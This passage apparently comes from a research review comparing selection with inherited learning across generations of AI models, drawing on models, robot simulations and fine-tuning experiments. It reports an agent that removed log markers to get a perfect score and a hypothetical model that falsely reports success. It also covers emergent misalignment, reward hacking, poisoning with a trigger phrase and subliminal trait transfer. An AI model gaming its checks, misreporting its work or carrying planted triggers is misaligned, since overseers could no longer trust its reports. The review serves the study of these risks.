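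Chance also affects selection more than inherited learning. Selection takes 145 generations, with a standard deviation of about 59 calculated from the model, because a few extra generations in which asking succeeds can greatly reduce the adapted lineage's share of the population. Inherited learning takes about 22 generations in almost every history. A lineage that closes a tenth of its gap each generation has 0.9^22, or just under a tenth, of the gap left after 22 generations, and its behaviour has moved from 0.40 to 0.58. The adapted lineage contributes almost nothing by then, since it is typically still far below 1% of the population.

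The figure of 6.2 generations calls for more caution. With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the whole gain comes from the assumption that every variant moves towards the optimum, closing a quarter of the gap on average. In the long run, adding that one variant has the same effect as raising λ from 0.10 to 0.34.

Choosing among variants adds much less in this example. Two variants bring the time down to 4.9 generations, five to 4.1 and twenty to about 3.7. Because ρ is 0.5, the search step can close at most half the gap, however many variants there are. If ρ is 1, G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit, although each extra variant adds less than the one before.

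Lo and Zhao also calculate how many variants an agent should make to adapt at the lowest cost. When one round of learning costs 1 unit, each variant costs 0.05 and λ is 0.10, the best number is nine for ρ = 1, five for ρ = 0.5, three for ρ = 0.2 and zero for ρ = 0.005. An agent that minimizes cost therefore makes fewer variants on harder problems, where each one achieves less.

### When learning is slow

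If λ is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.078, selection alone has a higher long-run rate (0.16) than inherited learning (0.10), but inherited learning reaches the 1% mark about 100 generations sooner. The figure of 45 generations in the next table is calculated from the model's equations; the other figures are Lo and Zhao's.

| | Long-run rate | Generations to 1% of initial regret |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.16 | 145 |
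| Inherited learning, λ = 0.01 | 0.02 | 223 |
| Inherited learning, λ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 45 |
| Inherited learning, λ = 0.10 | 0.21 | 22 |
| Inherited learning, λ = 0.90 | 4.6 | 2 |

The difference again arises because selection starts slowly. With λ = 0.05, selection alone catches up after about 310 generations. By then, regret in both populations has fallen to less than a trillionth of its initial value, and no practical test could tell them apart. The long-run ranking therefore doesn't reliably indicate which mechanism gets a population close to the optimum first.

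At λ = 0.01, inherited learning is slower than selection alone, even though selection operates in both cases. The maladapted lineage competes better after learning a little, so the adapted lineage spreads more slowly, and the learning is too slow to make up for this. The equations for all-or-nothing traits do not produce this effect, because they treat anyone who learns the trait as a full carrier at once. In Lo and Zhao's example, inherited learning reaches the 1% mark later than selection alone if λ is below about 0.016.

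Selection also does better when the maladapted lineage is further from the optimum. If p moves from 0.10 to 0.90, Δ is 1.76, and learning has the higher long-run rate only if λ exceeds 0.83. If one copy in 10,000 is adapted at the start, as before, selection alone cuts regret to 1% in about eight generations. A lineage that closes a tenth of its gap each generation needs 24 generations to do the same by learning alone. Inherited learning therefore saves the most time when the old behaviour is only mildly harmful to the copies that have it.

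### Learning towards the wrong target

So far, learning and search have aimed at the behaviour that really is best. Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator and the training share a wrong target, while the number of descendants still depends on the real environment. They prove that the learning lineage approaches the wrong target at the same long-run rate as it would have approached the right one. Making more variants speeds this up. The lineage's regret falls towards zero when measured against the wrong target, but its true regret settles at a positive value. The population eventually recovers, but only because the adapted lineage keeps the right behaviour and outgrows the learning lineage.

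Suppose the target is 0.55 when 0.60 is right. With λ = 0.10 and one variant per generation, the learning lineage will typically be within 0.003 of 0.55 after ten generations. Its true regret is then about 0.6·log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.45) = 0.0051, down from 0.081. This improvement reduces the adapted lineage's advantage to about 0.5% per generation. Starting from a share of 0.0001, the adapted lineage now needs log(10,000)/0.0051, or roughly 1,800 generations, to make up half the population, compared with 115 under selection alone.

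Smaller errors last longer. A target of 0.575 halves the error but cuts the adapted lineage's advantage to a quarter, which raises the time it needs to reach half the population to about 7,200 generations. A target of 0.20 makes the learning lineage worse than it was at the start, and the adapted lineage can overtake it in about 24 generations. Selection is therefore slowest to remove the errors that least reduce their carriers' number of descendants. In a family of AI models, these could include a disposition that seriously harms users but hardly affects which models developers build on.

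Lo and Zhao cite a real case of a flawed evaluation from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that modify their own code. The evaluation used markers in a log to detect when an agent had falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection corrects the error because they assume reproduction depends on the real environment. Developers choosing an AI model to build on may rely on the same faulty tests used in training. If their choices also favored 0.55, a lineage at 0.60 would shrink by about 0.5% per generation relative to one at 0.55.

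*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a companion model that deals directly with selection by humans. In it, AI lineages suffer failures that hit all their copies at once, and people can help them recover. Helping humans reduces an AI system's own reproduction, so selection favours helpfulness only if people direct their support accurately enough to the systems that helped them. If AI lineages can recover well enough by themselves, selection does not favour helpfulness even when people direct their support with perfect accuracy. Judging which systems deserve support also takes effort, while everyone may share the benefit, so people have a reason to leave the work to others.

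### What depends on the assumptions

The model starts with only two behaviours, and neither can mutate. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use the same rules of reproduction to analyse selection in a population with many fixed behaviours. If every f between 0 and 1 is equally common at first, the population's average behaviour after t generations is (k + 1)/(t + 2), where k is the number of generations in which answering succeeded. Although no individual learns anything, selection brings the average to exactly the estimate that a Bayesian statistician who started with no opinion about p would make from the same outcomes.

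With so many behaviours, the seed penalty disappears because there are always plenty of copies with an f near the best one. But progress later slows, because copies with nearly the best f grow almost as fast as those with the best. Average regret then falls roughly as 1/(2t) instead of exponentially. It reaches a tenth of the two-lineage example's initial value after about 60 generations, and a hundredth after about 600. These figures are based on averages at a given time, so they are not directly comparable with the 145 generations, which is when a population first reaches the mark. The rate 2Δ therefore depends on having two distinct behaviours, while the formula for inherited learning holds for any number of them, provided that every lineage learns towards the right target.

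Mutation could supply the right behaviour if no copy had it at the start, but it would not remove the delay. If one copy in a million mutates to the right behaviour, in a population large enough for this to happen at once, the new lineage needs about 170 generations to reach half the population. A family of 1,000 models would first have to wait about 1,000 generations for such a mutation, and the mutant's line might die out by chance. So learning keeps its advantage when the right behaviour is missing or very rare.

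A trait cannot be very rare in a small family, because at least one model must carry it. A starting share of 0.0001 requires at least 10,000 copies. If one model among 500 starts out adapted, the adapted share would reach one half in only about 77 generations by the same formula.

Lo and Zhao's learners also use more information than the outcomes provide. In every generation they move straight towards the best behaviour, although the outcomes show only whether answering or asking succeeded. Brennan and colleagues describe a learner that uses only this information. It moves a fraction λ of the way towards always answering when answering succeeds, and the same fraction towards always asking when asking succeeds. Its behaviour keeps fluctuating, and with λ = 0.10 and p = 0.6 its average regret levels off at about 0.026, a third of the initial value in Lo and Zhao's example. A smaller λ reduces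 the fluctuations but slows the learning.

A learner that keeps a count of all past outcomes does settle, but its average regret falls only as 1/(2t), the same rate as under selection among many behaviours. Inherited learning is then no faster than selection if the population is varied enough, though it keeps its advantage when the right behaviour is rare or absent.

The exponential rate for inherited learning requires much better information about the target than one outcome per generation. Training can supply this information, because a run that scores thousands of independently judged answers gives a precise estimate of what the judges reward. Brennan and colleagues note that enough independent judgments would reveal p within one generation. But a precise estimate does not help if the judges reward the wrong thing.

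The search step similarly assumes that no variant moves away from the target. If half of the variants instead move away by as much as the others move towards it, the search term in the long-run rate falls from 0.61 to 0.09 with one variant per generation. Producing several variants per generation can still speed up adaptation, because the evaluator can discard the bad ones. The benefit of search then depends mainly on how well the evaluator judges the variants.

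The assumption that λ is constant matters less. If λ varies, the remaining gap is the initial gap multiplied by each generation's 1 − λ. A lineage that alternates between λ = 0.20 and no learning progresses about as fast as one with a steady λ of 0.106. The result changes if learning fades away. For example, if λ starts at 0.10 and halves every generation, learning never closes more than 19% of the initial gap, and selection has to close the rest. Lo and Zhao do not estimate λ for any AI system, so their figure of 22 generations is an illustration rather than a forecast.

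Probability matching is the best strategy only when every copy faces the same state. If each copy's user judged it independently, the lineage would grow fastest by always taking the action that succeeds more often. Brennan and colleagues also model a mixed case with p = 0.8, in which all copies share a state in half of the generations and face separate ones in the rest. The best f is then about 0.88, and a lineage that matched p would lose about 2% of its growth per generation. Learning can close the gap to 0.88 as quickly as the gap to 0.80, but a developer who set the target by counting how often each action succeeds would wrongly choose 0.80.

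The model assumes that the adapted lineage never changes. This makes no difference when the target is right, because that lineage has nothing left to learn, but recovery from a wrong target depends on it. If developers train the adapted lineage on the wrong target too, both lineages converge on 0.55 and selection has no difference to act on. The population then never recovers, although the theorem's results about the learning lineage still hold. An old checkpoint with the right behaviour could serve as the unchanging lineage only if some developers kept building on it without the faulty training.

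## Simulations and automated systems run with and without inherited learning

Computer experiments can measure what inherited learning adds by running the same population twice and changing only whether offspring receive what their parents learned. In most of these experiments, individuals learn in both runs, but without inheritance each newborn starts from what its parent was born with and has to learn again. A population that learns this way is a stronger competitor than the selection-only population in Lo and Zhao's predicted ranking, which never learns.

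### Early experiments

In 1994, David Ackley and Michael Littman argued that learning can speed up evolution directly if individuals store what they learn in their genomes, as Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues (2019) recount in *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*. Experimenters often compare this with the Baldwin effect, in which offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but learning still influences who reproduces and so which inherited starting points spread.

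Darrell Whitley, Scott Gordon and Keith Mathias compared Lamarckian and Baldwinian search in the same year on a deliberately misleading problem. The individuals were strings of four bits, and each could improve itself by one small step. With an infinitely large population, the researchers could calculate how the shares of the 16 possible strings changed. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, report that this work and a later study of neural networks found that Lamarckian search tends to be faster on easy problems but more often gets stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The studies also found that Baldwinian search is slower but finds the best solution to hard problems more reliably. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, denied that Lamarckian algorithms are better for most problems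 in evolutionary computing.

Simulations of changing environments also cast doubt on the value of inherited learning. In 1999, Takahiro Sasaki and Mario Tokoro evolved neural networks in a world where food could turn poisonous and later become safe again. They varied how much of its learning each network passed on. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) reports that the networks that passed on less behaved more stably and adapted better. A 2007 study by Ingo Paenke and colleagues also found that inherited learning lost its advantage when the environment changed rapidly.

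### Robots that inherit controllers

Later experiments with simulated robots mostly favoured inherited learning. In these simulations, a child's body differs from its parents', so each new robot needs time to learn how to move. Jelisavcic and colleagues built their robots from blocks and hinges, as did Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*. De Bruin's team used soft cells that expand and contract.

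| Study | Task | Population | Generations | Runs | Learning trials per newborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelisavcic and colleagues | walk fast | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| Luo and colleagues | reach two targets in order | 50 | 30 | 20 | 280 |
| de Bruin and colleagues | travel far | 100 | 100 | 20 per setting | 50 |

In the Lamarckian runs of the 2019 study, each newborn received the five best controllers each of its two parents had after learning. In the Darwinian runs, it received controllers its parents had been born with. With 10 or 100 learning trials per newborn, the Lamarckian robots walked clearly faster. With 1,000 trials their lead was smaller, and the Darwinian robots caught up in the last generations, so inheriting learned controllers helped most when newborns had little opportunity to learn for themselves.

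A child also gained more from its parents' controllers when its body more closely resembled theirs. The correlations were weak, however, with magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.3, and a few bodies did better when they learned from scratch. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) cites a related 2026 preprint by Muff, Miras and Eiben, in which inheritance helped less when selection favoured novel bodies.

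Luo's team found that their Lamarckian populations took about 14 generations to reach the quality that the Darwinian ones reached in generation 30, the end of the run. This saved 16 generations, or 112,000 learning trials per run. The final Lamarckian populations also scored about 25% higher on average.

The Lamarckian newborns were better even before they had learned anything, although inherited controllers could have been poor at first but easy to improve. As a further control, the researchers gave each child a random body and let it keep its inherited controller. Newborns' gains from learning still rose over the generations, though more slowly than with evolved bodies. Luo's team concluded that some of the improvement came from controllers becoming robust enough to work in unfamiliar bodies.

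### When the surroundings change

When the environment changes, inherited learning can keep a lineage adapted to the old one. Offspring start with behaviour that suited their parents and have to unlearn it before they can learn what they need.

De Bruin and colleagues tested when this happens. They first put their robots on rough ground and redrew part of the terrain each generation. They tried four rates of change, the lowest being zero. Inherited learning helped at all four, but most when the ground stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a way of walking that works on one rough surface also works on another.

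The researchers then moved the robots to flat ground and reversed the required direction in every generation. A controller that moved a parent towards its goal would now move the same body away from the next goal. Inherited learning did harm with both learning methods they tried. It did more harm with reinforcement learning, which refines the behaviour it starts from, than with Bayesian optimization, which explores more widely.

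A small calculation, not taken from the study, shows why. Suppose the goal alternates between 1 and 0 each generation, and each robot closes half the distance between its starting behaviour and the goal. A robot that starts from the midpoint, 0.5, ends 0.25 away from the goal. If each robot instead starts where its parent ended, the final distance settles at 0.33. Inheritance becomes worthwhile when each goal lasts longer. If the goal changes every four generations, robots end an average of 0.22 away with inheritance and 0.25 away without it.

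Finally, the researchers added a sensor that indicated the required direction. Inherited learning became beneficial again, and reinforcement learning with inheritance went from the worst of the four combinations to the best. The sensor did not help the Darwinian robots, presumably because the direction never changes within a robot's lifetime, so no robot can learn how to respond when the signal changes. A line of robots that passes on what it learns accumulates experience of both directions, and after a few generations its newborns could move the right way before any learning.

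This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Food that turns into poison calls for opposite behaviour, much like a reversed goal, whereas a new patch of rough ground does not. The reversal in the robot experiment was also perfectly regular, so a robot would have done better to inherit from its grandparent, which had the same goal.

### Loss of diversity

The bodies in Luo's Lamarckian populations became alike faster than those in the Darwinian ones and ended up less varied. This did no harm in the experiment's fixed environment, but the researchers warned that such a population might have too little variation left to adapt if conditions changed.

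On some problems, inherited learning does worse even when the problem stays the same. Benito and colleagues compared methods of finding the largest group of points in a network in which no two are linked. Each run could evaluate 40,000 candidate groups. If a group contained linked points, an improvement step removed some of them to repair it. In the Lamarckian version, offspring inherited the repaired group. In the Baldwinian version, the repaired group determined the score, but offspring inherited the original one. The researchers tuned the population size and other settings separately for each method, then tested it on six types of network, with 7,500 networks per type and three runs per network.

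On large random networks of one type, the average group had 37.8 points with Lamarckian inheritance, 42.1 with Baldwinian inheritance and only 30.7 with no repair step. The Baldwinian populations stayed more varied than the Lamarckian ones throughout, but variety cannot fully explain their larger groups, because the populations without repair were also more varied and found smaller groups. On another problem, dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the division, Lamarckian and Baldwinian search performed almost equally well. For the same number of evaluations, Baldwinian search was the slowest to run because it had to repeat repairs that Lamarckian offspring inherited.

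The same paper proves that inheriting an improvement can hinder a search. The task is to turn a string of n bits into all ones, one block of k bits at a time. Until the current block is complete, it scores higher the fewer ones it has, so small improvements lead towards a block of zeros. With k = 4, a search without an improvement step has to flip all four bits at once to get from 0000 to 1111. Lamarckian search has to flip three, and the improvement step then flips the last one. If a mutation flips only two, the improvement step turns them back to zeros, and the offspring inherit 0000. Baldwinian offspring keep the two ones and can gain a third through a later mutation.

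For long strings with k = 4, doubling the length multiplies the expected number of generations by about 32 without an improvement step, 16 with Lamarckian inheritance and 4 with Baldwinian inheritance. These counts exclude the evaluations made during the improvement step. If each improvement takes n evaluations, Baldwinian search is the slowest for k = 2 and has the advantage only when k is at least 4.

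An AI developer could also use the Baldwinian method by fine-tuning several candidate checkpoints, seeing which learns best, and building the next generation from the weights that checkpoint had before fine-tuning. The developer would lose what the model learned in fine-tuning but avoid passing on any damage it caused.

### An artificial ecology

In robot experiments, researchers choose a score and breed from the highest-scoring robots. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, individuals instead reproduce whenever they have enough energy and space. They live on a grid of 1,024 sites where food regrows. On each turn, an individual can rest, harvest food or divide, and each action costs energy. Individuals die if they run out of energy, and a few die at random.

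Each individual has a table with a value for every action in each of 128 situations, which depend on its energy, the food at its site and whether it can divide. It usually takes the action with the highest value. It then moves that value 20% of the way towards the reward it received, which is mainly the change in energy plus a bonus for a birth. A child inherits its parent's original table plus some or all of what the parent learned.

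The main measure is how soon the population fills at least 95% of the grid and stays at or above that level for five samples in a row. Time is measured in sweeps, in which each site gets one turn on average. Each version had 20 runs of 20,000 sweeps. At the usual death rate, the population died out in every run when children inherited nothing their parents had learned. But this comparison provides little evidence about blind evolution, because the main experiments had no mutation, so every newborn in those runs started with an empty table.

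Wu and colleagues compared inherited learning with random changes to the table, allowing each population 512 changes of the same overall size. With inherited learning, all 20 populations filled the grid, after 2,290 sweeps on average. Only two did when the researchers shuffled the learned changes across the whole table, and none did when the changes were entirely random.

These controls were poor, though, because about a quarter of the random change (measured by its squared size) went to situations that can never occur, such as being able to divide with almost no energy. In a better control, the researchers kept the size of the change in each situation and randomized only which actions it favoured. With this control, 18 of 20 populations filled the grid, and the average was 7,160 sweeps if the two failures are counted as 20,000 each. The apparent difference between success and failure became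 a roughly threefold difference in speed. This control still preserved information about which situations the parents had met, so the threefold difference measures only the value of knowing which actions to prefer.

**Relearning.** To find out how inheritance helped, the researchers erased newborns' preferences once the population had used all 512 changes. Only six of 20 populations then filled the grid, whereas all 20 did when newborns kept their preferences. When newborns learned four times as fast, all 20 populations filled the grid even with the erasure. They took 1,610 sweeps, compared with 1,210 for those that kept their preferences. As with the walking robots, inheritance mattered less when newborns could learn quickly for themselves.

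Populations with inherited preferences filled the grid faster when newborns did not learn (1,390 sweeps) than when they learned at the normal rate (2,480 sweeps). The rewards favour actions that benefit the individual at that moment, including dividing, and these do not necessarily help the population.

The ranking could reverse if the researchers stopped adding new learning to the inherited tables. Individuals kept learning after that point but passed on only the table they were born with. The results table below covers one setting, with each failed run counted as 20,000 sweeps.

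| New learning stops being inherited | Runs that filled the grid: learned / random | Average sweeps: learned / random | Average number of changes: learned / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 20 / 20 | 1,000 / 1,870 | 46,888 / 47,796 |
| after 1,024 changes | 0 / 14 | 20,000 / 10,590 | 1,024 / 1,024 |
| after 150 sweeps | 0 / 0 | 20,000 / 20,000 | 1,073 / 444 |
| after 750 sweeps | 20 / 18 | 1,000 / 7,520 | 3,910 / 1,094 |

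The limit of 1,024 changes affected populations unequally, because each change requires a birth and populations with inherited learning reproduced faster. In an earlier experiment with the same setting, they used up their changes after about 134 sweeps, compared with 724 for the random control, so their inherited tables stopped improving very early. Those tables may have suited the mostly empty early grid better than the crowded later one, which would be another case of lock-in, but the study did not establish this.

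Both populations stop after 750 sweeps, but the one with inherited learning makes more than three times as many changes in that time. Wu and colleagues also ran a version that equalized the number and size of the changes, and compared making all the changes available at once with releasing them in eight batches. With inherited learning, releasing the changes in batches raised the average share of the grid that was full from 68% to 76%. They had predicted that it would also help populations fill the grid sooner, but no population reached the 95% mark.

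The same difficulty applies to comparisons between families of AI models. If one family releases new models more often than another, the family that is ahead after ten releases each may not be ahead after a year.

### Inherited checkpoints in automated AI development

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies inherited learning to neural networks. Several networks train at the same time. A network that performs poorly copies the weights and settings, such as the size of training steps, of a better one, then continues training with slightly altered settings. The copied weights pass on what the better network has learned, while the settings improve by random variation and selection.

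A newer system, CoEvo-RSI, lets an AI agent choose which earlier model weights to build on. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, and its harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts and tools and controls the order of its work. In each of ten rounds, an agent running on another language model proposes eight new harnesses and pairs them with checkpoints (saved weights) from any earlier round, or with a merge of several checkpoints. The system tests the pairs, fine-tunes the model in the best pair on its own successful attempts, and adopts the result only if it outperforms the previous pair.

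The success rate on smart-home instructions involving several devices rose from 11% to 76%. Accuracy in a test of identifying which AI agent caused a group of agents to fail rose from 26% to 71%. These gains are the combined effect of better harnesses, additional training and inherited weights.

To separate the causes, the researchers tested three reduced versions of the system on another test of this kind, scored partly by how often the system identified the exact step at which things went wrong. A version that changed only the harness did worse than the full system in every round. One that trained only the model never exceeded 35%, while the full system averaged 45% over three runs. The third version improved both but could build only on the latest generation. It got worse in round four and finished with the lowest score of all. The full system also got worse in round four, but it recovered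 and later successfully combined the weights from that round with new harnesses.

None of these versions restarted each round from the original Qwen3.5-9B weights while training on the same data, so the experiment gives evidence about which ancestor to inherit from, but not about how much the system gained by inheriting trained weights at all. The scores also varied considerably for other reasons. The step score ranged from 29% to 38% across single three-round runs that differed only in the number of harnesses per round.

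In another task, the model had to write database queries without exceeding a user's access rights. A checkpoint from round three made many formatting errors with the harnesses from rounds four to nine. With the harness from round ten, it made fewer than any other available checkpoint, and this pair produced the best result of the run. The harness is part of the model's environment, which can change back in ways that make an old checkpoint useful again, so an archive of checkpoints offers some protection against lock-in.

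Generations in such a system can be short. The three-round runs took between 17 and 21 hours, or six to seven hours per round.

### What carries over to large models

The experiments agree most clearly on how relearning affects the benefit of inherited learning. Inheritance saved the most time when newborns could learn little on their own and faced much the same task as their parents. It made little difference when learning was fast or trials were plentiful. It did harm when offspring needed the opposite behaviour and had no signal indicating this, when improvements led to a dead end, and in some cases when new learning stopped being inherited too early.

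For large models, the effort of relearning depends on what has been lost. With 1,000 trials per newborn, the walking robots of the 2019 study eventually caught up without inheriting what their parents had learned, but a language model that starts from random weights has to repeat its entire original training. Inheriting general abilities may therefore save developers far more time than it saved in the simulations. By contrast, if fine-tuning produced a single habit in an afternoon, a developer who returns to the earlier checkpoint can probably produce it again in another afternoon. Fine-tuned models also avoid one of the robots' problems, because they normally have exactly the same architecture as their parents.

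The simulated agents are too simple to show how one learned behaviour interferes with others. De Bruin's controllers had 321 adjustable numbers and the tables in the artificial ecology had 384, while a language model has billions. Most of the experiments also measured the same performance they rewarded, and none followed an unintended habit such as Cedar's false reports of success. How long such a habit lasts depends on how later training affects it, which has to be measured in language models.

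## Experiments on how well traits survive further training

λ is a single number in the models and simulations. In a trained network, it is the product of two quantities, a and r, that experimenters can measure separately. One round of training closes a fraction a of the gap between a model's present behaviour and the target. A fraction r of that gain remains after the next developer trains the model for another purpose. Suppose the faulty reward moves Cedar 60% of the way to the target, and half of this gain survives the customer-support training that produces Elm. Elm is then 30% of the way there, and λ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

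If the faulty reward acts only once, r determines how long the habit lasts. After Cedar, four rounds of unrelated training leave the line 4% of the way to the target if r is 0.5, and 39% if r is 0.9. If every developer in the line uses the faulty reward, the habit keeps coming back but may not reach the target. When the unrelated training weakens the whole habit, not just the latest gain, a line with a = 0.6 and r = 0.5 settles about 38% of the way to the target.

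### Broad dispositions from narrow training

The best-studied unintended disposition is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow task makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained only code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

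Betley's team used two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the model learned from what the answers implied about the assistant and not from the flawed code alone. But when Dubiński and colleagues worded their test questions like the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the second control's data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o models, and it stayed near zero for models trained on secure code.

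The share of misaligned answers depends on the model, the data and the grader. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports 27.7% after ordinary narrow fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 40% of the answers from a model with 14 billion weights were misaligned and 99% were coherent.

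Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also showed that training on bad data other than insecure code can cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch by reading the data, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

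Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and gets only a score for each, had the same effect. The researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they concluded that the broad disposition must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains it. They also found an internal feature that is active in text by morally dubious characters and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

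If this explanation is right, *a* can be high because later training only has to strengthen a character the model already learned to imitate in its original training. The character would then act like an attractor in cultural evolution, a form that many different inputs lead to.

Developers can limit the unwanted traits a model acquires during fine-tuning by stopping early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appears after the model has nearly finished learning the intended task. Stopping before that point eliminated the misalignment and kept 93% of the task performance on average. In a second set of experiments on medical data, early stopping avoided a related spread of untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

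A training run changes many behaviours at once, so no single value of *a* describes it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and 13 training sets, each compared with a harmless control. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

### Reward hacking

Cedar's habit began with a reward it could earn without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximizes the measured reward while bypassing or degrading the intended objective. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning could lead to emergent misalignment. Their result matters because the bad behaviour came from the kind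 of training that companies use, without anyone writing a dataset of bad answers.

OpenAI found that the habit of cheating generalized less. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. Both companies' results suggest that a model like Cedar would probably be dishonest about more than test reports.

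### The number of bad examples

A small quantity of bad data can matter as much in a large training set as in a small one when it teaches a rare behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce meaningless text after a certain phrase. Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but none learned it reliably from 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

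The same rule held for fine-tuning. When the team increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and kept the number of harmful ones the same, the behaviour took hold about as often as before, so dilution hardly lowers *a* for this kind of behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tested a broad disposition by mixing correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Because the total never changed, the share and the number of bad examples rose together, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. Dilution might work better against broad dispositions than against a learned response to a special phrase. Harmless documents do not contain the special phrase, so the model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it, whereas every piece of good advice directly counters a tendency to give bad advice.

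Dubiński and colleagues found that dilution often narrows a broad disposition without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the usual test questions, which have nothing to do with programming. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and one trained on 90% did so 25.0% of the time. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

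A tester who used only the standard questions would have estimated *a* to be close to zero for all of these models. Elm's makers could make the same mistake if they tested it on customer questions but never on code.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model can also acquire a disposition from another model's output when that output has no visible connection to the disposition. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the method. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student may then express enthusiasm for cats when asked about its favourite animal.

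The effect is strongest when teacher and student are versions of the same model. Cloud's team gave a mathematical reason for this. If the two start with the same weights, under suitable conditions a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely related the teacher and student must be by varying one property at a time in Pythia, a family of small models, most of them with 160 million weights. The middle column below gives the share of runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal in those runs.

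| Teacher and student | Runs that beat all controls | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

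Tang and colleagues show that transfer between different models happens more often than chance would predict. It is usually very weak, but it was strong in a few runs, including a rise of 61 points in one pair that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

Experiments with larger models consistently show strong transfer within a model family, but they conflict on whether weak transfer occurs between families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, made by Alibaba. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The other student, Meta's Llama, named it in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and the OLMo models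 in either direction. For instance, OLMo students of a tiger-loving Qwen teacher named the tiger in 6.2% of answers, down from 11.3% before training. Traits cross between families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers, according to several studies that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews.

Some models seem immune to subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding, with a larger effect in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, but found essentially none in Ministral and did not identify the reason. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole phenomenon to the common practice of training a small adapter instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia while training all the weights, so an adapter cannot be necessary, although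 it may strengthen the effect.

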